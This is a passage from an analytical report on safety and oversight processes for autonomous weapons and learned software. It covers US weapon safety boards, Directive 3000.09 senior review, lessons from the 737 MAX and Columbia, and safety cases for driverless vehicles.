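Before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the weapon's future users must formally agree. This person must hold a rank equivalent to that of the official accepting the risk, which makes it harder for an acquisition chief to pressure a junior officer. This check is useful because the officials who accept risks are also responsible for delivering weapons. But civilians who might be near the weapon have no equivalent representative in this procedure.

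These rules appear to be current, since the Air Force (2026) still refers to MIL-STD-882E in a supplement to safety rules, which it issued on 1 May.

### A sentry gun that decides alone

Suppose the army removes the operator from the sentry gun described earlier, so that the gun fires whenever its classifier reports an attacker. The hazard is Catastrophic because a mistake could kill someone, and the software falls into category 1 because nobody can step in before the shot. Together these ratings give the software an index of 1, so the project must analyse the code as well as everything above it.

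For hand-written software, this is hard work but worthwhile. Suppose one line in the original gun's program allowed firing only if the operator had authorised it, the authorisation had not expired and the classifier had reported an attacker. Engineers commonly test such a line with modified condition/decision coverage, which requires them to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Four tests are enough. In one, all three conditions are true and the gun fires. In each of the others, exactly one condition is false and the gun must not fire. If a programmer has typed "or" in place of "and", at least one test will fail.

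The same method reveals almost nothing about the classifier. Its program multiplies pixel values by parameters, adds up the results and repeats this many times. Processing one photograph can run nearly every line, so engineers could cover almost all the code without learning whether the classifier labels a farmer carrying a spade as an attacker. That error would come from the parameters, which are set during training.

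Reading the code has the same limitation. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) lists questions for reviewers of index 1 software: whether the logic is accurate and as simple as possible, whether the program contains unused code or unintended functions, and whether the programmers have allowed for every normal and abnormal input. A reviewer can answer these questions for the program that runs the network, and the answers may all be reassuring. If the project then marks its code analysis as complete, that is a good example of what Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

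Engineers cannot test every input to a learned function. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021) that a project probably cannot complete the full level of rigour for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe. They are Navy engineers, and the office that houses the Navy's review board paid for their research, so this is close to an admission from inside the system. Hall had expected existing weapons review to handle autonomy with minor changes. Four years later, Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote that engineers had no guidance on analysing learned functions for safety, and that this would prevent the Navy from certifying them.

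One paper includes a table of the people with a stake in a safety-critical weapon system. In the table, the safety engineer and the board member both know that the software matters for safety but have no suitable set of tasks to apply. The programme manager is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk. The person who will use the weapon assumes that it is safe.

Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend giving the software less control. If the sentry gun reaches category 3, its index becomes 2 and the standard no longer requires code analysis. Category 3 requires someone to complete the command to fire, along with independent protection against each hazardous condition. Putting an operator back in front of a screen does not by itself meet these requirements. If the software raises an alarm and the operator must react at once to prevent an accident, the gun is still in category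 2, with an index of 1. An operator who sees only the classifier's own camera picture, with a red box around the supposed attacker, is not a very independent source of information.

Lowering the index also only partly solves the problem, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the design. Nagy and Sivapragasam themselves ask what such an analysis can mean when even a network's developers have a limited understanding of how it works. Devoid and Middendorf, in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, argue that learned components need their own specialised safety process. Until one exists, an honest project team with a gun like this one would record the risk as High and send it to the top acquisition official, rather than complete a form that suggests somebody has inspected how the classifier makes decisions.

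### Boeing 737 MAX: reviewers on the company's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep an airliner out of service in the United States by refusing to certify its design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to check much of the work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose and paid these employees, and they reported to its managers.

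The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version of MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high. It could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees.

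In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition for activating it, and raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees per activation. A false reading from a single angle sensor could now set off a much larger movement, and do so again after the pilots had corrected it. This happened in the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

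A change of this size should have reopened the safety assessment. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general they did not. The FAA had the formal power to say no, but the people who might have used it were reviewing an earlier, weaker version of the software.

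In 2016, Boeing surveyed its own authorised safety reviewers, and investigators for the House of Representatives' transportation committee later obtained the results. Of those who replied, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey recorded perceptions and does not show that pressure changed any decision about MCAS. But when this many reviewers worry about reporting pressure, their signatures are weaker evidence than they appear to be.

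After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to examine how Boeing managed safety and delegated authority. By the time the panel reported in February 2024, Boeing had given the unit's reviewers more managerial independence by moving them further from the managers whose projects they checked. The panel thought that this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But the reviewers' financial independence remained weak, and the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first.

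### Columbia: safety staff who depended on the programme

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth. The shuttle broke up, and all seven astronauts died.

Foam had come off on many earlier flights, although the shuttle's original requirements did not allow it, and managers gradually came to see it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank struck one of the booster rockets, and the programme kept flying while engineers studied the cause. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from outside the shuttle, but managers did not get them.

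The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in August 2003 that NASA's many safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. In meetings they could go along with the programme's conclusions or argue against people who had far more data. Engineers worried about the wing also had to prove that it was unsafe, when the programme should have had to show that it was safe.

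The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check for itself that each shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Nobody can know whether such an authority would have saved Columbia, but it would have had to rule on the foam strike of October 2002 before the next launch, and its members would not have had to explain a delay.

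By this measure, the joint review of American weapons is only partly independent. The boards have their own chairs and technical criteria, but the programme manager pays for the review, and acquisition officials can grant exceptions.

### Are boards too slow and too ignorant?

Many engineers dislike review boards, for some good reasons. A board may spend a day on a weapon that its builders have worked on for years, and it will often ask questions they settled long ago. Preparing for the review takes skilled people away from fixing faults. Delay can also lead to deaths if soldiers have to use an older, less safe weapon in the meantime. The Pentagon has taken an interest in this burden, and issued a memo on repeated safety reviews in 2026.

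Even an independent board may approve a polished but weak argument, as outside advisers did with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

Builders' greater knowledge of their machine is a poor reason to let them approve it. On Forrestal, two teams each knew their own job but were wrong about what the other had done. A board needs enough expertise to recognise when a question hasn't been answered, and the authority to withhold agreement until it has been, but it doesn't need to understand a fuze better than its designer does. Where reviewers are badly outmatched, as at NASA, the sensible remedy is to give them their own analysts and data.

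The complaint about speed is weaker for ordinary weapons than it may sound, because a 45-day wait is short in a programme that lasts years. The boards can also hold reviews by telephone or in writing, and they review urgently needed weapons first. Much of the delay that people blame on boards probably comes from projects that arrive late with incomplete evidence, although we can't tell from the rules how often this happens.

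The complaint is harder to answer for learned software. If developers retrained the sentry gun's classifier every week, they would have about six newer versions by the time the boards met to discuss the first. The boards could instead approve a fixed set of tests and error limits that every version must pass, and require a full review whenever the software gains more control or moves to a new environment. This rule would have required a full review of the change to MCAS. But the tests would catch a bad retraining only if they included the situation the new version gets wrong, and the boards have no established method for choosing those tests.

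## How autonomous weapons are approved for development and fielding

Once activated, autonomous weapon systems can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In the United States, they need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials as well as a review by a safety board. This approval, known as senior review, is separate from the weapon safety review and the legal review, although people often confuse the three.

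### Safety, legal and senior review

Weapon safety review boards like the Navy's look for ways a weapon could hurt people by accident, such as a rocket firing on a carrier's deck.

In a legal review, lawyers ask whether armed forces could lawfully use the weapon as its designers intend. They check whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but has required its own legal reviews since the 1970s.

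Suppose the sentry gun from the earlier examples fires at everyone who crosses the depot fence, including a soldier with his hands up. A lawyer should reject it even if it does this reliably and never goes off by accident, because the law of war protects people who surrender. Learned software makes the lawyer's job harder, because whether soldiers can direct the gun at military targets then depends on how often its classifier is wrong, and only engineers can supply that error rate.

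In senior review, officials decide whether the U.S. Department of Defense should build or field the weapon at all, given how well commanders can foresee and control what it will do. The rules are in the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. A weapon that passes senior review still needs the other two reviews.

### Which weapons need senior review

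The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a ship after launch is semi-autonomous if a person chose that ship. An operator can also select a particular formation of tanks, but "all tanks of this model" doesn't count as a specific group because it is a general class.

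The boundary is not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for single tanks, it is uncertain whether they are still engaging the group a person selected.

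Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review. The sentry gun could fall on either side of the line, depending on how the army sets it up:

| Version of the gun | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| An operator selects each person before the gun can fire | No, it is semi-autonomous |
| The same gun has a second mode in which it selects people itself | Yes, because of the second mode |
| The gun selects people itself while an operator watches and can stop it | Yes, because its targets are people |
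| The gun selects incoming drones itself during a sudden or massed attack on the staffed depot, while an operator watches and can stop it | No, it defends a staffed site against equipment |
| An automatic jammer replaces the gun and blocks the drones' radio signals without an operator | No, it uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

The exemption in the fourth row also covers the defence of ships and vehicles with people aboard, and of uncrewed vehicles on operations. An aircraft counts as "equipment" even when it has a crew, so the term is less reassuring than it sounds. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft with operators at their screens.

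The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or software that is not part of a weapon system. That software could include a planning tool that recommends targets to a commander.

The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to attack. A new setting or order could move such a weapon into a different category with no visible change to the hardware. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, but this rule only works if someone notices that the use has changed.

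The service developing a weapon initially decides whether to submit it for review. It has to document any claim to an exemption before development and again before fielding. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but the directive doesn't require it to.

### Who signs, and what they must see

Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding, it needs approval again from the Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman, and also from the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the purchase and upkeep of weapons. Any one of the three officials can block the weapon at either stage.

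Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype. An experimental gun therefore needs approval for fielding before it guards a real depot, but not for use on a test range.

The officials check similar subjects on both occasions, first as designs and plans and later as results:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
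|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement | Demonstrations show that they can do so with the actual controls, procedures and training |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | The protections are in place, and someone will monitor changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action | Testers have assessed the weapon in those conditions, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly |
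| Artificial intelligence | Plans follow the department's AI principles | The weapon's deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

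None of these checks has a numerical pass mark. The directive calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Reasonably, it doesn't require avoiding all risk by never firing. But officials must decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable, and they may never have to publish the number.

The requirement for quick reprogramming lets engineers correct a classifier that starts marking farmers as attackers, but each retraining means more work for the testers.

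The working group that supports the three officials has members from the offices for policy, research, acquisition, law, testing and AI, and from the Joint Staff. All are government employees or serving military personnel, and their own offices pay their expenses. This makes them more financially independent than the safety boards, whose time the programme manager pays for. But they are part of the same department, and the Secretary of Defense sets its priorities.

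### When a modified weapon must come back

After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change requires tests to show that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review only if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The difference could be in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures.

The army would almost certainly need another senior review if it moved the sentry gun from a desert depot to a port full of dock workers, or if the gun was approved to shoot at drones and the army wanted it to shoot at people. It is harder to say whether retraining the gun's classifier on 5,000 extra night-time images would require one. The algorithm would have changed in the sense that its parameters are different, but the gun would have the same job in the same place.

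The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that a change in a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require new tests. An operating state is the weapon's current status, such as searching, tracking or firing. Retraining could change whom the weapon fires at without changing any of these states, so testers shouldn't rely on a list of them to find every important change. The broader rule, that every later change needs suitable tests, is more useful here.

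In the first approval, the officials could set error limits for later versions, as the safety boards could. Those limits would largely determine which updates need another review. If the officials approved "the sentry gun" without limits, the project team would have to judge whether its own update was substantial enough to send back for review.

### The waiver for urgent military need

Any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't define "urgent" or specify when a waiver ends. A weapon that receives a waiver must still meet the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

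A waiver removes the only stage at which officials outside the service have to agree that the weapon should exist. That can be justified in a war, when people could die during a three-month wait. But tired people are also most likely to misread weak evidence when they are rushed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

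### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

Every weapon under the directive, including those exempt from senior review, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each shot, although many people think it does.

People who write about these weapons often distinguish three roles for the operator. A person "in the loop" selects each target, a person "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack, and a person "out of the loop" does neither once the weapon is active. The directive permits all three. The Congressional Research Service explains that people can instead exercise judgement when deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

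For example, a commander might learn that an attack on the depot is likely tonight. Her patrols confirm that the strip of ground beyond the fence is empty, and she knows the classifier's error rate in the dark. She switches the gun on from midnight until four and sets it to cover only that strip. Nobody approves individual shots, but she has made an informed decision about the conditions under which the gun may fire. If she switched it on beside a busy road without knowing how it performs there, she would have exercised very little judgement.

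The US government said in a 2018 paper that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. The main argument for this flexibility is that any fixed rule would suit some situations badly. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and an operator who had to approve each interception could be too late. In other situations, a person has time to examine every target.

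But "appropriate" gives a reviewer no clear point at which to refuse. Two officials could look at the same gun and test results and disagree without either breaking the rule. So the standard depends heavily on who applies it and whether they insist on evidence, such as a trial in which real operators had to decide when not to switch the gun on.

### Has any weapon been through senior review?

In 2019, almost seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo senior review. No later case appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service noted in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. Just Security knew of no report that the US military had authorised offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no department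 statement ruling them out. Just Security mentions projects that might eventually qualify as such weapons, including an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis.

The public record doesn't explain the lack of cases before 2019. The services may not have wanted such weapons, or the exemptions may have covered the ones they did want. Project teams may also have kept an operator in the loop partly to avoid the extra approval, in which case the requirement for senior review influenced designs even though no review took place.

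It also contains no example of the three officials refusing a weapon, attaching conditions to one or noticing something that a project had missed. The Navy's safety board has conducted reviews for decades, but outsiders must judge senior review almost entirely by its written rules. Congress may know more, because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

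### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and put speed ahead of most other aims. It also directed the department to use AI models free of usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. This issue led to a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February.

President Trump went further on 5 June with a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described it as an instruction to speed up adoption. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security argued for clearer definitions instead of a complete overhaul. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it remains unclear whether the Pentagon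 has issued a new version. The law requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, but not to the public.

On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo intended to get anti-drone weapons to bases and other sites much sooner. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* sets out the memo's main terms. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If an official hasn't acted on a request after 30 days, the person who made it must notify the Secretary's office.

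Officials must also treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who refuses a request must send a written reason to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort. The task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. Under a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, officials must record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

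Much of this is reasonable. If the Army has thoroughly tested a drone jammer, the Navy gains little by repeating the tests for the same use. The memo also doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. But "same configuration" is hard to apply to learned software. A gun with a retrained classifier looks the same and may have the same part number, and no one can tell whether the change creates a new risk without investigating.

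The rule on refusals is more worrying because a reviewer who refuses must explain the decision to a task force whose purpose is to get these weapons into use, which reduces her managerial independence. Some counter-drone guns may also be exempt from senior review because they defend staffed sites against equipment. For any that are exempt, the main outside checks are the safety and legal reviews that the memo speeds up.

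Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Pentagon wants a path to the command by October 2027 and a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate defence bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. That could bring testers closer to the people who will use the weapons. It would also put buying and testing under one commander, who might be reluctant to publicise a failure. Only the Senate's version of the bill included the provision, so it may not become law.

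### What the Government Accountability Office found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of the Pentagon's AI safeguards, on 14 October 2026. It covers "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, including oversight, testing and monitoring, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

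The auditors surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

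EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 use cases had oversight bodies set up in guidance or being set up, and that the other seven officials expected continuous monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the study, the Air Force told the auditors that it had too little information about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. Without that information, a reviewer would struggle to check the training images for a sentry gun.

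Ten projects are too few to show how common any of this is. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and the auditors did not claim that their 10 were typical. Even if they had picked the projects at random, with three "don't know" answers out of 10 the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when it may be reasonable not to have settled on monitoring. The officials answered between June and August 2025, so their answers cannot reflect the effects of the 2026 orders.

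If the Pentagon said that everyone responsible for an AI project knew how the department would monitor it, a survey of just three of them could disprove it. Their answers would matter most if one of the three projects was a weapon awaiting senior review, because the reviewing officials must confirm that monitoring is in place before the weapon is fielded.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had 10 authorised posts, but only three were filled in February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that they had problems during this gap that more collaboration could have eased.

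These gaps affect senior review. The three officials must check that an AI weapon is consistent with the 2022 plan, yet almost half of that plan's tasks were unfinished. They also rely on advice from the chief AI officer, whose office runs the understaffed division. Since August 2025 that officer has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who helps approve weapons for development, so a chief AI officer who thinks a weapon is not ready may have to disagree with his boss.

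The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. GAO told NPR that the Pentagon had done neither by 22 October. Officials in the AI office had already said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

### Speed against caution

Hegseth argues that moving too slowly endangers national security more than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The war in Ukraine partly supports his argument. By one estimate, drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties there, and an army that takes years to approve a defence against them will lose soldiers in the meantime. Jamming also makes remote control unreliable, which is a good reason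 to want weapons that work without a radio link. The US government argued in a March 2018 paper that automated targeting could reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more accurate.

The case for slower review is that mistakes become more frequent as more guns are fielded. Suppose the sentry gun wrongly identifies a harmless passer-by as an attacker once in 10,000 encounters, and 50 people walk past it each day. One gun would make such a mistake about every 200 days. A hundred guns at similar sites would make one about every two days, and because they share a classifier, they would probably make the same kinds of mistake. A few weeks of testing before the army bought the other 99 could prevent many deaths.

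Careful testing can also help soldiers use a weapon sooner. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works well in operations. Operators who know where a classifier fails can avoid those situations and may be more willing to rely on it elsewhere.

There is little evidence that senior review holds weapons back. No weapon had needed it by 2019, and the four barriers listed in the counter-drone memo are network approvals, radio frequencies, safety reviews and legal reviews. Senior review could still discourage engineers from proposing autonomous designs, but cutting it would not obviously get many weapons to soldiers faster. Sharing test data and adding reviewers, including in the seven empty posts, would probably do more to give the department the speed it wants, and neither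 would require anyone to lower the standard of evidence.

### How Britain's process differs

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to defence AI in general, so they cover a target-planning tool even if it never controls a weapon. The American directive might not require any senior review of that tool.

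The British process also depends more on risk than on whether a person or the machine selects the target. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their system throughout its life, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer for responsible AI who oversees this work. Legal review is a separate step, which Britain must take because it ratified Additional Protocol I. For weapons, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is nearly as flexible as the American wording.

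In the British system, the sentry gun's classifier would need a risk assessment even if the team put an operator in front of a screen. But the outcome depends on the assessment being honest, and the team and the responsible officer may work for the organisation that wants the gun. In the American system, an autonomous gun that fires at people must go to three named officials, even if its builders rate the risk as low, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

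## Safety cases: arguing that a driverless vehicle is safe enough

Driverless cars in the United States need no federal approval comparable to that for autonomous weapons, which may need the agreement of three senior officials. Car makers certify their own vehicles. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars, but the developer still largely decides whether its software is ready. Several developers explain their reasons for that decision in a document called a safety case.

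### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, gives a similar definition in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025). Britain's defence standard, quoted in slides from the Japanese science agency JST, also expects the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six British industries use safety cases and proposes them for advanced AI.

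A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians". Evidence includes test results, hazard analyses and driving records. The argument explains why the evidence is good enough to support the claim. Engineers often draw the three in goal structuring notation, a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

For a vehicle, the stated environment is its operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Here is part of a short safety case for an invented driverless taxi, with one branch carried down to its evidence:

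| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Operational design domain | City-centre streets with limits up to 50 km/h, in daylight, dry or in light rain |
| Main claim | The taxi is acceptably safe without a driver in these conditions |
| Claim 1 | It recognises when it is about to leave these conditions, and stops somewhere safe |
| Claim 2 | Within these conditions, it avoids people, vehicles and objects |
| Claim 3 | If a part fails, it stops without creating a new danger, such as blocking an ambulance |
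| Claim 4 | The company notices when any of these claims stops being true, and acts |
| Claim 2.1, supporting claim 2 | The taxi hits someone who steps out from between parked vehicles less than once in 100 million miles |
| Argument for 2.1 | People step out this close about once in 100,000 miles, and the taxi fails to stop less than once in 1,000 such events |
| Evidence for 2.1 | 50 such events in 5 million miles with a safety driver; 3,000 runs on a test track with a dummy and no collision |

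A checklist would show only that the team had tested the taxi with pedestrians, and a test report would give the number of runs, 3,000, and the result. Neither would explain why 3,000 runs are enough, which depends on how often people step out in front of the taxi on these streets. If they did so ten times as often, the same track results would no longer support claim 2.1.

A reviewer can also raise a defeater, which is a reason the argument might fail even though its evidence is accurate. In this case, all 3,000 runs used an adult-sized dummy on a dry track, but the taxi will also meet children in the rain. Suppose the team repeats the runs with a child-sized dummy on a wet track, and the taxi hits it four times. The engineers then limit the taxi to 30 km/h beside parked vehicles and repeat both sets of runs without a collision. The safety case should record the objection, the four collisions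 and the new speed limit, so that nobody later removes the limit to shorten journeys.

Claim 3 mentions an ambulance because the usual definitions of safety leave out a kind of harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a driverless car may immobilise itself when it cannot handle a situation, which lowers the risk of a crash but can hold up emergency vehicles. A safety case that counted only collisions would miss these delays.

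A claim missing from a safety case is often more dangerous than one that was badly tested. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has come from failing to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to faults in the requirements or in the hazard analysis and assumptions behind them. Learned components are also hard to verify, so a reviewer of the taxi's case has to question the pedestrian detector's test results as well as look for missing hazards.

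### What UL 4600 asks for

The standards organisation UL published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety of autonomous products, in 2020. Koopman led the early drafting. Developers who follow it must write a safety case that covers the whole vehicle throughout its life, including its sensors, machine learning, maintenance, software tools and the people around it. The standard has long lists of topics, and for many of them the developer must either deal with the topic or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no minimum number of test miles or maximum crash rate, so the developer has to choose a target and defend it.

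The developer must also obtain an independent assessment, in which qualified people who did not write the safety case check that it is complete and that its evidence supports its claims. These assessors have technical independence, in the sense used earlier for review boards, but their financial independence may be weak because they need not be regulators and the developer can pay for their work. They can confirm only that the argument is sound for the target the developer chose, not that the public should accept that target.

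After launch, developers track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds. For claim 2.1, the indicator would be the number of collisions with people who step out from between parked vehicles. Koopman explains that one incident doesn't necessarily invalidate a safety case, because it may be the one in 100 million miles that the case allowed for. The company should check the whole fleet's record for a trend. But an early incident can be informative. If the taxi's true rate were one collision in 100 million miles, the chance of a collision in the first million would be only about 1 per cent, so a company that had one that early should suspect its estimate before it blames bad luck.

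### How Waymo and Aurora decide to launch

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has two layers of checks. In the first, called the Safety Framework, staff compare test results for each new software release with acceptance criteria covering the vehicle's hardware, its driving and the company's operations. The second is the safety case, which Waymo describes as an independent check on whether the framework itself is appropriate. In a 2020 account of its methods, the company described a safety board of senior executives at the top of this system.

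Waymo's main claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from car industry standards. Koopman thinks this is too weak a standard because it means only that a car isn't dangerous enough for a recall. He compares it to calling something non-toxic, which doesn't make it food. The objection has some force, since "unreasonable" is loose enough for a company to decide that the risk it has measured is reasonable. Strict acceptance criteria could answer the objection, but outsiders can't check whether Waymo's are strict enough without seeing the thresholds and results for each release.

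Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. Its main claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicles are proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora planned to launch after closing the case, meaning that staff had supplied and accepted the evidence for every claim that applied. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. A safety advisory board of outside experts advises the company's managers but doesn't grant permission to launch.

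A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, which makes the lorries. PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts in the vehicle, but Aurora maintained that its system didn't need the observer. The request shows that a supplier can sometimes press an objection harder than an adviser can, because the developer can't easily do without the supplier.

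Executives at both companies answer for growth as well as safety. A closed safety case helps them because staff must say in advance what evidence they need, which makes it more awkward to lower the standard a week before launch. But it doesn't make the people who accept the evidence independent.

### Why the answer is 275 million miles

The simplest evidence for a driverless car would be a long record without any deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how long that record would need to be. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, when 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. The chance of a death in any one mile was therefore:

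F = 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.0000000109

The chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F. If every mile carries the same risk, the chance of getting through n miles is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. For a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark, this chance starts near 100 per cent and falls as the miles accumulate. Kalra and Paddock looked for the distance at which it drops to 5 per cent:

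Rⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R) = −2.996 ÷ −0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

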